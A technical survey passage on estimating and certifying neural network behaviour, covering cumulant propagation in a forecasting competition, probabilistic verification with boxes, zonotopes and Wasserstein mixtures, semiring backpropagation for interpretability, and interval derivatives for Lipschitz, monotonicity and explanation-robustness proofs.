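The entry described there combines analytic estimates with sampling and was about twice as good as plain sampling. It samples inputs and compares their average activations in layer 6 with an analytic estimate, which is still accurate at that depth. A difference between the two indicates that the sample is unrepresentative, and the program uses that difference to correct the average output. Team Puffi reduced its squared error by 17.6% with a similar correction at layer 9.

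For Phase 2, which closed in October 2026, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods. The networks had 16 layers of 1,024 neurons, and the budget again allowed about 65,000 runs. An early entry, *Complementary errors beat either branch*, averaged covariance propagation and sampling with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, which lowered its score from 4.05 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.04 × 10⁻⁷. The two methods' errors were almost uncorrelated, so they partly cancelled.

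A purely analytic method then did far better. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a version of K = 3 cumulant propagation that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard on 10 September. It scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹, more than 200 times better than the score of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ that 504aldo reports for sampling. 504aldo directed the work, and the AI model Claude wrote the code.

ARC's original algorithm would have taken 3.7 times the compute budget, so 504aldo first rearranged the calculation to fit. The next change halved the error with almost no extra computation by approximating part of the fourth cumulants with one number per layer, multiplied by the covariances. Later, compressing the third cumulants from early layers cut the computation by about a quarter and raised the error only slightly. Adding samples no longer helped, because their errors were too large compared with those of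 the analytic estimate.

The leading scores at that time were about half of 504aldo's, and 504aldo did not know how the methods behind them worked. Sampling alone probably doesn't explain those scores, since using even inputs had improved on sampling by a factor of only about seven in Phase 1.

The different results in the two phases fit the conjecture that the error depends on L/n, the ratio of depth to width. This ratio was 1/8 in Phase 1 and 1/64 in Phase 2, so for K = 3 the conjecture would make the squared error about 500 times smaller in Phase 2. A network with four layers of 256 neurons also has a ratio of 1/64, and cumulant propagation had already outperformed sampling on that network by a factor of 10 to 100.

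## Guaranteed bounds on probabilities

Cumulant propagation can estimate how likely an output is, but it can't prove that the estimate is close. A proof needs sets as well as distributions. The simplest way to combine them is to cut the input space into boxes and compute each box's probability from the input distribution. A sound analysis of each box then has one of three results: the property holds everywhere in the box, it holds nowhere, or the analysis can't tell. This gives

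total probability of the "everywhere" boxes ≤ P(property) ≤ 1 − total probability of the "nowhere" boxes.

Suppose x is a standard Gaussian, and we want the probability that y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is above 0.5. With cuts at −1, 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives:

| Values of x | Probability | Interval for y | Is y above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | 0.159 | [1, ∞) | Everywhere |
| −1 to 0 | 0.341 | [0, 1] | Undecided |
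| 0 to 1 | 0.341 | [0, 1] | Undecided |
| above 1 | 0.159 | [1, ∞) | Everywhere |

The probability therefore lies between 0.317 and 1. Two more cuts, at −0.5 and 0.5, settle the undecided pieces. Between 0.5 and 1, y exceeds 0.5 except at a single point, which has probability 0. Between 0 and 0.5, y never exceeds 0.5. The same holds on the negative side, so both bounds become 0.617, the true value.

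Because of the dependency problem, intervals need the cut at 0 as well. Zonotopes would manage without it.

### Choosing where to cut

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, let the bounds decide where to cut. Their algorithm starts with the whole input space as one box and the trivial bounds 0 and 1, then repeats these steps:

1. Select the undecided boxes with the largest probabilities.
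2. Bound the network's output on each of them, for example with CROWN.
3. Add the probability of every "everywhere" box to the lower bound, and subtract that of every "nowhere" box from the upper bound.
4. Split the boxes that remain undecided.

A bounded side splits at its midpoint. A side that is infinite in both directions splits at 0, and one that runs from 0 to infinity splits at 1, then 2, then 4. In the example, these rules cut first at 0, then at −1 and 1, then at −0.5 and 0.5, as above.

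The method needs an exact probability for each box. This is easy to compute for independent inputs with known distributions, and for mixtures of such distributions. Correlated Gaussian inputs are a linear function of independent ones, so the algorithm can add this function to the network as an extra first layer and divide the space of independent inputs into boxes instead.

A formula can also combine several bounded probabilities. One test of fairness in hiring requires a disadvantaged group's rate of job offers to be at least 0.8 times the rate for an advantaged group. If the two rates lie in [0.36, 0.38] and [0.40, 0.42], interval arithmetic places their ratio between 0.86 and 0.95, which proves that the network passes. If the bounds are too wide to decide whether it passes, the algorithm refines them. It could run forever if the ratio were exactly 0.8.

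On a robustness problem for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, the algorithm took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, SpaceScanner. Boetius and colleagues do not account for rounding errors, so their guarantee holds in exact arithmetic. They also note that the general problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any NP problem. It is therefore at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, which only requires deciding whether a solution exists.

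### Sets that carry probability

In the example we knew the exact distribution of x. Often part of the uncertainty is random and part is plain ignorance. Suppose a sensor reports x = v + e, where v is a fixed offset somewhere between 0 and 0.2, and e is random noise that equals −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼. All we know about x is then

[−1, −0.8] with mass ¼, [0, 0.2] with mass ½, [1, 1.2] with mass ¼.

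A Dempster–Shafer structure is a list of sets with masses that add up to 1, where the distribution of each mass within its set is unspecified. The lower probability of an event S is the total mass of the sets that lie inside S, and the upper probability is the total mass of the sets that overlap S. In the example network, the three sets become [0.8, 1], [0, 0.2] and [1, 1.2]. The probability that y is above 0.5 is therefore exactly ½, while the probability that y is above 1.1 could be anything from 0 to ¼.

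A single interval with mass 1 gives ordinary interval arithmetic, and a list of single points gives an ordinary discrete distribution. Structures of this kind can also enclose a p-box, a pair of lower and upper limits on the cumulative distribution function P(X ≤ x). A p-box can describe a Gaussian whose mean is known only to lie between 0 and 1.

To add two independent variables, the method adds every set of one to every set of the other and multiplies their masses. But neurons are rarely independent. In the example with the Gaussian x, p and q are each 0 with probability ½. If we treated them as independent, we would put mass ¼ on p = q = 0 and wrongly conclude that y is 0 with probability at least ¼, when the true probability is 0.

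A sound rule exists for unknown dependence, but its bounds are loose because they must hold for every way p and q might vary together. The rule can only place P(y above 0.5) between 0.31 and 0.80, however finely we divide the distributions of p and q.

### Zonotopes with mass

Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda avoid this loss in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* by dividing each input's distribution into intervals, each with a probability mass, and building one zonotope for every combination of intervals. If the inputs are independent, the zonotope's mass is the product of the interval masses. They then propagate each zonotope through the whole network by the usual rules, leaving its mass unchanged. They never have to add two neurons' distributions, because each zonotope describes all the neurons at once.

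They compared this with two simpler methods on a small network. One of its outputs is ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b), with a uniform on [−2, 2] and b uniform on [−1, 1]. This output is at least 2 exactly when a is at least 1, so the true probability is 0.25.

| Intervals per input | A separate structure for each neuron | One zonotope for all inputs | One zonotope per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
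| 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0, 0.8] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0, 0.76] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0, 0.751] | [0.25, 0.251] |

With 1,000 intervals per input, the three methods took 2.4, 1.2 and 3 seconds. Only the last one converges to the true value as the intervals get finer. The method in the third column runs a single zonotope through the network and then attaches distributions to its input symbols. Finer intervals don't tighten its ReLU approximations. These approximations also introduce new symbols, which could have any distribution between −1 and 1.

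On ACAS Xu, Goubault and colleagues bounded the probability that the first of the five possible advisories gets the highest score. The five inputs had independent Gaussian distributions, cut off at the ends of their ranges. Dividing them into 5, 80, 50, 6 and 5 intervals gave 600,000 zonotopes. The comparison is with ProbStar, a 2023 tool that propagates sets either exactly or approximately but estimates their probabilities numerically. These are three of the nine networks tested:

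| Network | Zonotopes with mass | ProbStar, approximate sets | ProbStar, exact sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | [0, 0.020] in 46 s | [0.000003, 0.053] in 207 s | 0.000019 in 1,424 s |
| 2-2 | [0.004, 0.081] in 48 s | [0.020, 0.094] in 299 s | 0.035 in 2,103 s |
| 3-6 | [0.017, 0.111] in 52 s | [0.021, 0.107] in 452 s | 0.034 in 5,224 s |

The ProbStar times were measured on a faster computer, so the difference in speed would be larger on the same computer. On a rocket-landing controller, the new method was again faster, taking 69 to 84 seconds compared with 449 to 2,216 seconds for approximate ProbStar. The new method also gave lower upper bounds in all four cases.

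ProbStar's numerical estimates can be inconsistent. For another ACAS Xu property, the zonotope method took a quarter of a second to prove that the probability is exactly 1. ProbStar gave 0.977 with exact sets and a range of 0.9801 to 0.9804 with approximate ones. The first result lies outside the second, so at least one must be wrong.

The guaranteed bounds are still too wide for rare events. On network 1-6, the upper bound is about 1,000 times ProbStar's estimate. If that estimate is roughly right, 600,000 ordinary runs on random inputs would typically be enough to show that the probability is below 0.0001, with less than a one in a billion chance of error. An absolute guarantee therefore takes more computation than near certainty. But sampling requires a fully known input distribution, whereas sets with mass also work when the distribution is only partly known.

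The researchers chose the numbers of intervals by hand. A simple automatic refinement took 112 seconds on network 1-6 and gave an upper bound of 0.028.

Their method assumes independent inputs. For dependent inputs, they use a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another separately from each variable's own distribution. They carry the copula through the network together with a structure of intervals for each neuron. With 100 intervals per input, this narrows the small network's bounds from [0.05, 0.52] to [0.23, 0.27], close to the zonotope result. The wrapping effect still widens the intervals.

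Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, allow both the masses and the copula to be uncertain. Each mass is then an interval too, which can sometimes be narrowed because the masses must add up to 1. If three masses lie in [0.2, 0.5], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.2], the first must be at least 0.4, because the other two add up to at most 0.6. The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues have not yet implemented the method.

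### Probabilistic abstract interpretation

Another approach also divides the inputs into cells with known probabilities, but adds an assumption about how probability is distributed within each cell. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) applies this approach, which comes from program analysis, to neural networks.

Suppose an input takes whole-number values from −3 to 3. Its distribution is a list of seven probabilities, and any function of the input acts on this list as a matrix F that moves each probability to its new value. To save work, we keep only three totals, for negative, zero and positive. A matrix A adds up the seven probabilities to get these totals. Going back requires a matrix G that turns three totals into seven probabilities. No G can restore what A has discarded, so the method uses the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse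 of A, which here spreads each total evenly over its cell. Among all lists that are constant within each cell, the result is the closest to the original in terms of squared differences. The rule for the function on the coarse description is then

F# = A′FG,

where A′ adds up the output probabilities. The matrix F# is small, and it replaces F in the analysis.

In Zhang and Wiklicky's example, two independent inputs are uniform on these seven values, and two neurons each compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The method gives a probability of 4/7 that both neurons are 0 and 3/7 that both are positive. These probabilities are exact because the inputs really are spread evenly within each cell.

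Suppose two inputs are independent and each is −1 or 3 with equal probability. Their sum is positive unless both are −1, so it is positive with probability ¾. The coarse description records only that each input is negative or positive with probability ½. It doesn't determine the sign of the sum when the inputs have opposite signs, which happens with probability ½. Dividing that ½ evenly among negative, zero and positive sums gives a total probability of 5/12, or about 0.42, that the sum is positive. Lower and upper probabilities instead give a range from ¼ to ¾, which contains the true value.

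Probabilistic abstract interpretation thus gives estimates, not bounds. Zhang and Wiklicky describe it as an average-case analysis that is "not safe". They also multiply the coarse matrices of successive layers, which adds another approximation because the analysis spreads the probabilities evenly again after every layer.

For continuous inputs, they use a grid. In their experiment, a network with 887,530 parameters classifies handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels. They divide the image into 16 blocks and make each block completely dark or completely bright, which leaves 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. The training images determine how likely each pattern is. A bright top-left corner makes the network more likely to output "3". But images made of 16 plain blocks look little like digits, so this result may reflect how the network treats unfamiliar images more than how it classifies handwriting.

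Zhang and Wiklicky (2026) propose two alternatives to the grid in *Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*. The first fits a smooth curve to the input probabilities, such as a polynomial or a sum of bell-shaped bumps. A layer f then turns the curve h(x) into h(f⁻¹(x)). For f(x) = 2x + 1, this moves each bump and doubles its width. If h is a density, the result must be divided by 2 to keep the total probability at 1. The formula requires f to have an inverse, which ReLU doesn't have because it sends all negative numbers to 0.

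The second alternative groups the inputs into clusters, assigns each cluster's probability to its centre, and runs the network only on the centres. With a standard Gaussian x and two clusters, the centres are −0.798 and 0.798, and the example network returns 0.798 for both. This is the correct mean of y, but the method gives a probability of 1 that y is above 0.5, while the true probability is 0.617.

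### Mixtures with a certified distance

We can replace a distribution with a few points and still get a guarantee if we keep track of how far the probability has moved. The 2-Wasserstein distance measures this. It is the square root of the smallest mean squared distance over all the ways of moving probability that turn one distribution into the other.

No transport plan gives a smaller distance than moving every value to the nearest chosen point. For a Gaussian, this distance has an exact formula. In the two-cluster example, the squared distance is the variance of x within each half, which is 0.363, so the distance is 0.603. The function |x| never moves two numbers further apart, so the true distribution of y is also within 0.603 of the single value 0.798. The mean of y must therefore lie between 0.195 and 1.401. Bounding the two linear layers separately would double the distance bound, because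 each layer can stretch distances by a factor of √2. Using more points reduces the error, and with 100 well-placed points the distance for x falls to about 0.016.

Adams, Patanè and colleagues (2024), in *Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes*, use this idea mainly for networks with random weights and fixed inputs. If the weights are Gaussian, the first layer's output is Gaussian too. The algorithm then proceeds layer by layer:

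1. Replace the distribution with a finite set of weighted points.
2. Apply the activation function to each point.
3. Apply the next layer's random weights. Each point becomes a Gaussian, so together they form a mixture of Gaussians.
4. Merge similar Gaussians if there are too many, and start again.

The algorithm bounds the 2-Wasserstein error of each replacement and merger, then combines these bounds into one for the whole network. Moment propagation also replaces each layer's output with a simpler distribution, but without such a bound. Adams and colleagues prove that using enough points and Gaussians makes the bound as small as desired. The bound covers the joint distribution of the outputs at any finite set of inputs, for both trained and untrained networks. In their experiments, small mixtures were usually accurate, but the computation needed for a small certified error grew with depth.

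Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, pass random inputs through a general nonlinear function. The input distribution only has to lie within a given Wasserstein distance of a known one. Their method produces a discrete distribution and a Wasserstein distance within which every possible output distribution is guaranteed to lie. Their tests include a ten-dimensional nonlinear system.

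A certified distance bounds the error in the mean directly, but it says less about events. If the distance is W, then for any margin δ > 0

P(y > t) ≤ P(approximation > t − δ) + (W/δ)².

With W = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, the last term is 0.01, so even an excellent approximation can't prove that an event has a probability of one in a million unless W is much smaller.

### Why many inputs are a problem

| Method | Result | Computation grows with |
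|---|---|---|
| Adaptive boxes (Boetius and colleagues) | Guaranteed bounds on an event's probability | Number of boxes needed to decide the property |
| Zonotopes with mass (Goubault and colleagues) | The same, also for partly known inputs | Product of the numbers of intervals |
| Grids and clusters (Zhang and Wiklicky) | Estimates | Number of cells or clusters |
| Gaussian mixtures (Adams and colleagues) | Guaranteed distance between distributions | Number of points, and depth |

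Every method in the table describes a distribution by finitely many pieces. Dividing each input into ten intervals gives 100,000 pieces for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, but 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. Adaptive splitting avoids many of these pieces, but a piece contributes to the bounds only if it is small enough for the method to decide whether the property holds throughout it, and still has a noticeable probability. If we halve the range of each pixel just once, the average piece has a probability of 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻²³⁶.

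Approximating a distribution with points works no better in high dimensions than using boxes. In d dimensions, halving the Wasserstein error takes roughly 2^d times as many points. For a layer of 64 independent neurons, each with variance 1, a single point at the mean is at a Wasserstein distance of 8 from the layer's distribution. Splitting ten of the directions in two requires 1,024 points and only reduces the distance to about 7.6. Small mixtures work much better if most of the variance lies in a few directions.

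Sampling avoids this growth. If none of N randomly sampled inputs violates a property, the probability of a violation is below 3/N with 95% confidence, however many inputs the network has. Reducing the chance that the bound is wrong to one in a billion raises the bound to about 21/N.

High dimension is less of an obstacle when the noise is so small that a single box contains most of its probability. Suppose a verifier proves that an image of a digit keeps its classification if each of its 784 pixels changes by at most 0.1. If every pixel has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.026, all the changes stay within this limit about 91% of the time. The proof therefore guarantees a correct classification with a probability of at least 0.9, provided the original classification was correct. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance that all 784 changes stay within the limit is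 practically zero, and so is the lower bound that the proof gives.

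## Other algebras for the gradient: semirings and interval derivatives

Intervals and distributions describe the values a network can produce, while the gradient gives the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly. Training relies on gradients, and researchers also use them to find out which inputs matter to a prediction. But one number per input doesn't show which neurons carried the effect, and that number may be different at other input values, even nearby ones. Semirings help with the first problem and intervals with the second.

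### A sum over paths

Each edge of the computation graph has a local derivative, the rate at which an operation's result changes with one of its arguments. The weight of a path is the product of the local derivatives along it, and the gradient is the sum of these weights:

dy/dx = Σ (over all paths from x to y) Π (over the edges of the path) local derivative.

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) traces the formula to a 1974 paper by Friedrich Bauer. In the example network at x = 0.5, the two paths have weights 1 and 0.

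Listing the paths is hopeless in larger networks. With ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, 10²⁰ paths lead from each input to each output. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients, avoids the list by factoring. Suppose an edge with derivative a leads to a neuron from which two paths, with weights b and c, continue to the output. Since

ab + ac = a(b + c),

the algorithm can add b and c at the neuron and multiply by a once. It then handles each edge only once, and there are only about 90,000 edges between the hidden layers. The shortcut works because multiplication distributes over addition.

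### Replacing plus and times

Other pairs of operations also allow this shortcut. A semiring is a set with two operations, ⊕ and ⊗, and two special elements, 0̄ and 1̄, such that:

- ⊕ is associative and commutative, and adding 0̄ changes nothing.
- ⊗ is associative, and multiplying by 1̄ changes nothing.
- ⊗ distributes over ⊕.
- Multiplying anything by 0̄ gives 0̄.

The elements of a semiring can be objects other than numbers, such as sets of strings. *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2026) describes a small graph with a few equations and solves them in different semirings. With minimum and addition, the solution is the length of the shortest path. With sets of strings, the solution describes all of the infinitely many paths.

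Du and colleagues' generalised algorithm has three steps:

1. Run the network as usual and compute all the local derivatives.
2. Set B = 1̄ at the output and B = 0̄ at every other node.
3. Go through the nodes from the output back to the inputs. For each node v and each node u that feeds into it, replace B(u) by B(u) ⊕ (dv/du ⊗ B(v)).

This is backpropagation when the semiring uses ordinary addition and multiplication. Another semiring combines the same paths into B at each input using its own addition and multiplication, and the number of operations still grows only with the number of edges.

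Suppose three paths have weights 3, −2 and 0.5:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 − 2 + 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Strongest path | max(3, −2, 0.5) | 3 |
| Path entropy | Spread of the shares 3/5.5, 2/5.5 and 0.5/5.5 | 0.92 nats |

The gradient of 1.5 does not show that one path is twice as strong and that another partly cancels that path. The path entropy measures how evenly the effect is spread across paths. If pᵢ is path i's share of the total absolute weight, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is 0 if one path has all the weight and log 3 ≈ 1.10 if three paths have equal shares.

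The expectation semiring yields the entropy in a single backward pass. Its elements are pairs, with the rules

⟨a, b⟩ ⊕ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨a + c, b + d⟩

⟨a, b⟩ ⊗ ⟨c, d⟩ = ⟨ac, ad + bc⟩.

Each edge with local derivative w gets the pair ⟨|w|, |w| log|w|⟩. Multiplying these pairs along a path with weight g gives ⟨|g|, |g| log|g|⟩, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Adding the pairs for all paths gives ⟨Z, S⟩, and the entropy is log Z − S/Z. In the example, Z = 5.5 and S = 4.34, so the entropy is 1.70 − 0.79 ≈ 0.92.

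### The trouble with negative weights

To find the strongest path, Du and colleagues replace addition by the maximum and keep multiplication. They call this the max-product semiring and define it on all real numbers, but there it is not a semiring:

−1 · max(2, 3) = −3, while max(−1 · 2, −1 · 3) = −2.

Suppose a neuron h has derivative −1 with respect to an input, and two paths with weights 2 and 3 lead from h to the output. The full paths from the input have weights −2 and −3, so the higher weight is −2. The algorithm keeps only the 3 at h, so it returns −3, the lower weight.

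Taking absolute values fixes this, because multiplying by a non-negative number never reverses an order. The computation then finds the path with the largest effect in either direction, but not the sign of that effect. *The Gradient of Algebraic Model Counting* (Maene and De Raedt, 2025) defines the same pair of operations only for non-negative numbers.

Du and colleagues' program keeps the signs in a different way, by storing both the most positive and the most negative path weight at each node and swapping their roles whenever a local derivative is negative. In effect, each node holds an interval, [2, 3] at h and [−3, −2] at the input. The program finds the right path even though the stated semiring would not, so this problem doesn't affect the experiments.

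The most positive path may still not be the one of interest. At x = −0.5, the example network has a path of weight 0 through p and one of weight −1 through q. The maximum selects the path through p, which has no effect.

Path weights also depend on how the function is written. At x = 0.5, the formula 2·ReLU(x) − x has paths of weight 2 and −1. The gradient is again 1, but the strongest path is now 2 and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.64. The strongest path and the entropy therefore describe the program rather than the function. This is appropriate for studying a network's inner workings, but it makes comparing different architectures risky.

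### Following the strongest path through a transformer

Du and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they could predict the answer. They trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether the first number in a list of ten appears again later. A sensible solution uses attention to compare the first token's query with the keys of later tokens. The strongest paths matched this solution. For the first token, they ran mainly through the query, and the paths with the largest weights overall ran through the repeated token's key.

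They then analysed a six-layer version of BERT, a language model that Google trained to fill in missing words. They hid a verb in each of 670 sentences and measured how much higher BERT scored the correct form, such as "have", than the incorrect one, such as "has". Every sentence contained a distracting noun, such as "band" in "albums produced by this band".

For the subject of the sentence, the strongest path through the earlier layers ran mostly through the skip connections, which copy a layer's input directly to its output. In the last layer the path ran entirely through attention, with 76% of the gradient going through the keys. The distracting nouns showed a similar pattern with smaller weights. Du and colleagues suggest that the keys matter because BERT has to give the subject and the distracting nouns the right amounts of attention.

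Part of this result follows from the architecture. BERT reads its prediction from the position of the hidden verb, and in the last layer another word can affect that position only through its key or its value. The result therefore could not have shown a skip connection there, and the informative part is the split between keys and values. Altering the keys and checking whether the prediction changed would give stronger evidence, since a gradient only describes the effect of very small changes.

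Entropy did not consistently rise with difficulty, although Du and colleagues expected harder tasks to use more paths and so have higher entropy. They trained two-layer transformers on artificial tasks and measured difficulty by the loss a model accumulates while learning from growing amounts of data. As difficulty increased, entropy fell for yes-or-no tasks, but first fell and then rose for tasks that involved counting ones. In BERT, the number of distracting nouns had almost no correlation with entropy among sentences of similar length.

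Entropy rose with sentence length and network width, but both add paths to the graph. So far, entropy has no established interpretation beyond its definition.

The method is also slow in practice. With the software Du and colleagues wrote for it, computing all three quantities for one sentence could take several minutes.

### Gradients of logical formulas

Later work has made semiring backpropagation faster and applied it outside ordinary networks. Maene and De Raedt use it for logical formulas whose variables have probabilities, which a neural network may supply. Take the formula "(A or B) and C", where A, B and C are independent and have probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8. Three assignments make the formula true. Multiplying the probabilities within each assignment and adding the results gives 0.44. Replacing every probability with 1 makes the same calculation count the assignments, and replacing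 plus with "or" and times with "and" makes it determine whether there are any.

Maene and De Raedt define the derivative with respect to C as the result of repeating the same calculation with C set to true. With probabilities, this gives 0.55, the ordinary derivative. The definition also makes sense for true and false, where small changes don't exist.

Their algorithm saves work on long products. The derivative of c₁ ⊗ c₂ ⊗ c₃ with respect to each factor is the product of the others. Dividing the whole product by each factor would be quick, but a semiring may have no division. Multiplying out every case separately takes a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of factors. The algorithm instead computes two lists of running products, one from each end:

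1̄, c₁, c₁ ⊗ c₂ and c₂ ⊗ c₃, c₃, 1̄.

Multiplying the lists entry by entry gives all three derivatives. On 100 formulas from a competition, the finished program took 7.8 milliseconds on average with probabilities, compared with 289 for a version that followed Du and colleagues' method and 7,662 for PyTorch. PyTorch is built for a small number of large matrix operations, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

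*Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods* (Ondel Yang, Corro and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finite-state models, which are common in speech recognition. The paper reports that the method works with any semiring and runs about ten times faster than leading differentiation software.

### Pairs of intervals

All these quantities describe the network at a single input. To bound the gradient over a whole region, an analysis can give each node a pair, (value, derivative), in which both parts are intervals. The rules for sums and products are

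(u, u′) + (v, v′) = (u + v, u′ + v′)

(u, u′) · (v, v′) = (u · v, u′ · v + u · v′).

Pairs of a value and its derivative can be added component by component and multiplied using the product rule from calculus. These rules have the same form as those of the expectation semiring. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) uses them with ordinary numbers to differentiate probabilities, and calls the result the "gradient semiring". The rules also work with intervals. For x in [1, 2], the pair for x is ([1, 2], 1), and x · x becomes ([1, 4], [2, 4]). The second interval is the exact range of the derivative, 2x.

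ReLU has slope 0 below zero and slope 1 above it, but no derivative at zero itself. The analysis uses Clarke's generalised derivative, which at a kink includes every slope between those on the two sides. An unstable ReLU therefore multiplies the derivative by [0, 1]. For the example network on [−1, 1], this gives:

| Node | Value | Derivative |
|---|---|---|
| a = x | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| b = −x | [−1, 1] | −1 |
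| p = ReLU(a) | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| q = ReLU(b) | [0, 1] | [−1, 0] |
| y = p + q | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |

The range for the derivative is exact, although the range for the value is twice as wide as it should be. The derivative's range can be used to correct the value's. The network returns 0 at x = 0 and its slope stays within [−1, 1], so y can't exceed 1 on [−1, 1]. Intersecting this bound with the computed range, [0, 2], gives the true range, [0, 1].

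Interval derivatives also have a dependency problem. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but on [−1, 1] the interval rules give the slope a range of [0, 2]. This happens because the rules treat the two ReLUs as independent, so both can be on or both off at the same time.

Smooth activations are harder to bound tightly because their derivatives contain further products. The sigmoid σ has derivative σ(1 − σ). For inputs in [−1, 1], both factors lie in [0.269, 0.731], so interval arithmetic gives [0.072, 0.534] for the derivative, but the true range is [0.197, 0.25]. Singh and colleagues note that a derivative program can contain two to five times as many nonlinear operations as the original.

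Pairs work best when there are few inputs, because each input needs its own derivative part. With many inputs, it is faster to bound all the neurons first and then run backpropagation with intervals. Intervals don't form a semiring, because in general only A(B + C) ⊆ AB + AC holds, not equality. But backpropagation computes the factored form A(B + C), so its bounds are sound and at least as tight as those from adding up the paths one by one.

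Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, do this with whole matrices. If two matrices have centres A and B and radii R and S, every entry of their product lies within

|A|S + R|B| + RS

of the corresponding entry of AB. The formula also covers uncertain weights. It can be looser than the endpoint rule, giving [−2, 18] for [1, 3] · [2, 6] instead of [2, 18], but it consists of fast matrix products. Bounding the gradient takes about as much computation as four ordinary runs.

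In *A Dual Number Abstraction for Static Analysis of Clarke Jacobians*, Laurel, Yang and colleagues (2022) bound generalised derivatives for images that are rotated, covered in haze or changed in contrast. In *A General Construction for Abstract Interpretation of Higher-Order Automatic Differentiation*, they extend the approach to second and higher derivatives.

### Lipschitz constants

A Lipschitz constant L for a region limits how fast a function can change there. Moving each input by at most ε within the region changes the output by at most Lε. For a network with one output, we can get such a constant by finding the largest absolute derivative with respect to each input over the region and adding these values together.

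A quicker method takes the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer and multiplies these sums. For the example network this gives 1 · 2 = 2, while the interval derivatives give the true value, 1. The product also does not depend on the input region. For ReLU(x) alone it is 1 even on [−2, −1], where the function is constant and the true value is 0.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, get tighter bounds by replacing intervals with linear bounds. They add the operations of the backward pass to the network's graph and bound the enlarged graph as one network. An earlier method, RecurJac, used plain intervals wherever a derivative of uncertain sign meets an unstable ReLU. Linear bounds record how the result depends on the incoming derivative, so later terms can cancel. Exact methods could handle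 only tens of neurons, but this one works on convolutional networks of practical size. Splitting into cases by the signs of neurons tightens the bounds further.

### Monotonicity

A network that assesses loan applications should perhaps never lower an applicant's score because of a higher income, all else being equal. Proving this directly would mean comparing pairs of applicants, but it is enough to show that the lower bound on the derivative of the score with respect to income is at least 0.

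Singh and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts whether a person has a high income from the Adult census data set. The network has 87 inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons with tanh activations. For each of 100 people, they let age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours vary together within a box and kept the other inputs fixed. They then counted how many of the 500 derivatives, five per person, had a range that excluded 0, which proves that the prediction only rises or only falls with that input within the box.

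The box radius ε is measured in standard deviations. At ε = 0.4, a typical box covers ages from 33.2 to 44.1 and working weeks from 35.5 to 45.4 hours.

| Method | How it performed as the box grew | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Count fell sharply from ε = 0.05 | 0.079 s |
| Zonotopes | Reliable up to 0.2, close to zero by 0.6 | 12 s |
| Pasado | Count stayed high up to about 0.6 | 39 s |

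Pasado improves on ordinary zonotopes by treating the whole chain-rule expression f′(z) · d as one operation, where z is a neuron's input and d is an incoming derivative. Ordinary zonotope rules add a new noise symbol for each nonlinear step inside it. Pasado adds only one:

1. Compute f′(z) · d at a grid of points and fit a plane Az + Bd + C to them by linear regression.
2. Find the largest gap D between the plane and the function.
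3. Return the plane plus Dε_new.

The second step must be exact for the bound to be sound. For a fixed z, the difference between the function and the plane is linear in d, so its extremes lie at the ends of d's range. Along each of those edges only z varies, so Pasado only needs to check the corners and the points where f″(z) · d = A.

The proofs hold only near the 100 people tested. The boxes also include impossible inputs, with capital gains as low as −1,900 dollars, so some failures may concern these inputs.

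### Explanations that stay put

Many explanations of image classifiers highlight the pixels with the largest derivatives. An attacker can often change the explanation completely by altering the image imperceptibly, without changing the classification. Interval derivatives can rule this out for a given region of input space. If one pixel's derivative lies in [0.5, 0.9] throughout the region and another's lies in [0.1, 0.4], the first pixel always has the larger effect there.

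Such clear gaps are rare in ordinary networks, so Wicker and colleagues train networks to have them by adding the total width of the derivative intervals to the loss. A width of 0 would mean that the network is linear in the region around each training image.

On handwritten digits, they considered attacks that try to move the explanation to a small block near a corner of the image. They proved that no possible image could produce such an explanation for a fully connected network trained this way. They chose by eye the distance that defined a successful attack. Each increase of 0.01 in the training radius reduced accuracy by about two percentage points. Accuracy fell by 5% on skin photographs and 3% on chest X-rays, and they could prove substantial results only for the networks trained with the interval penalty.

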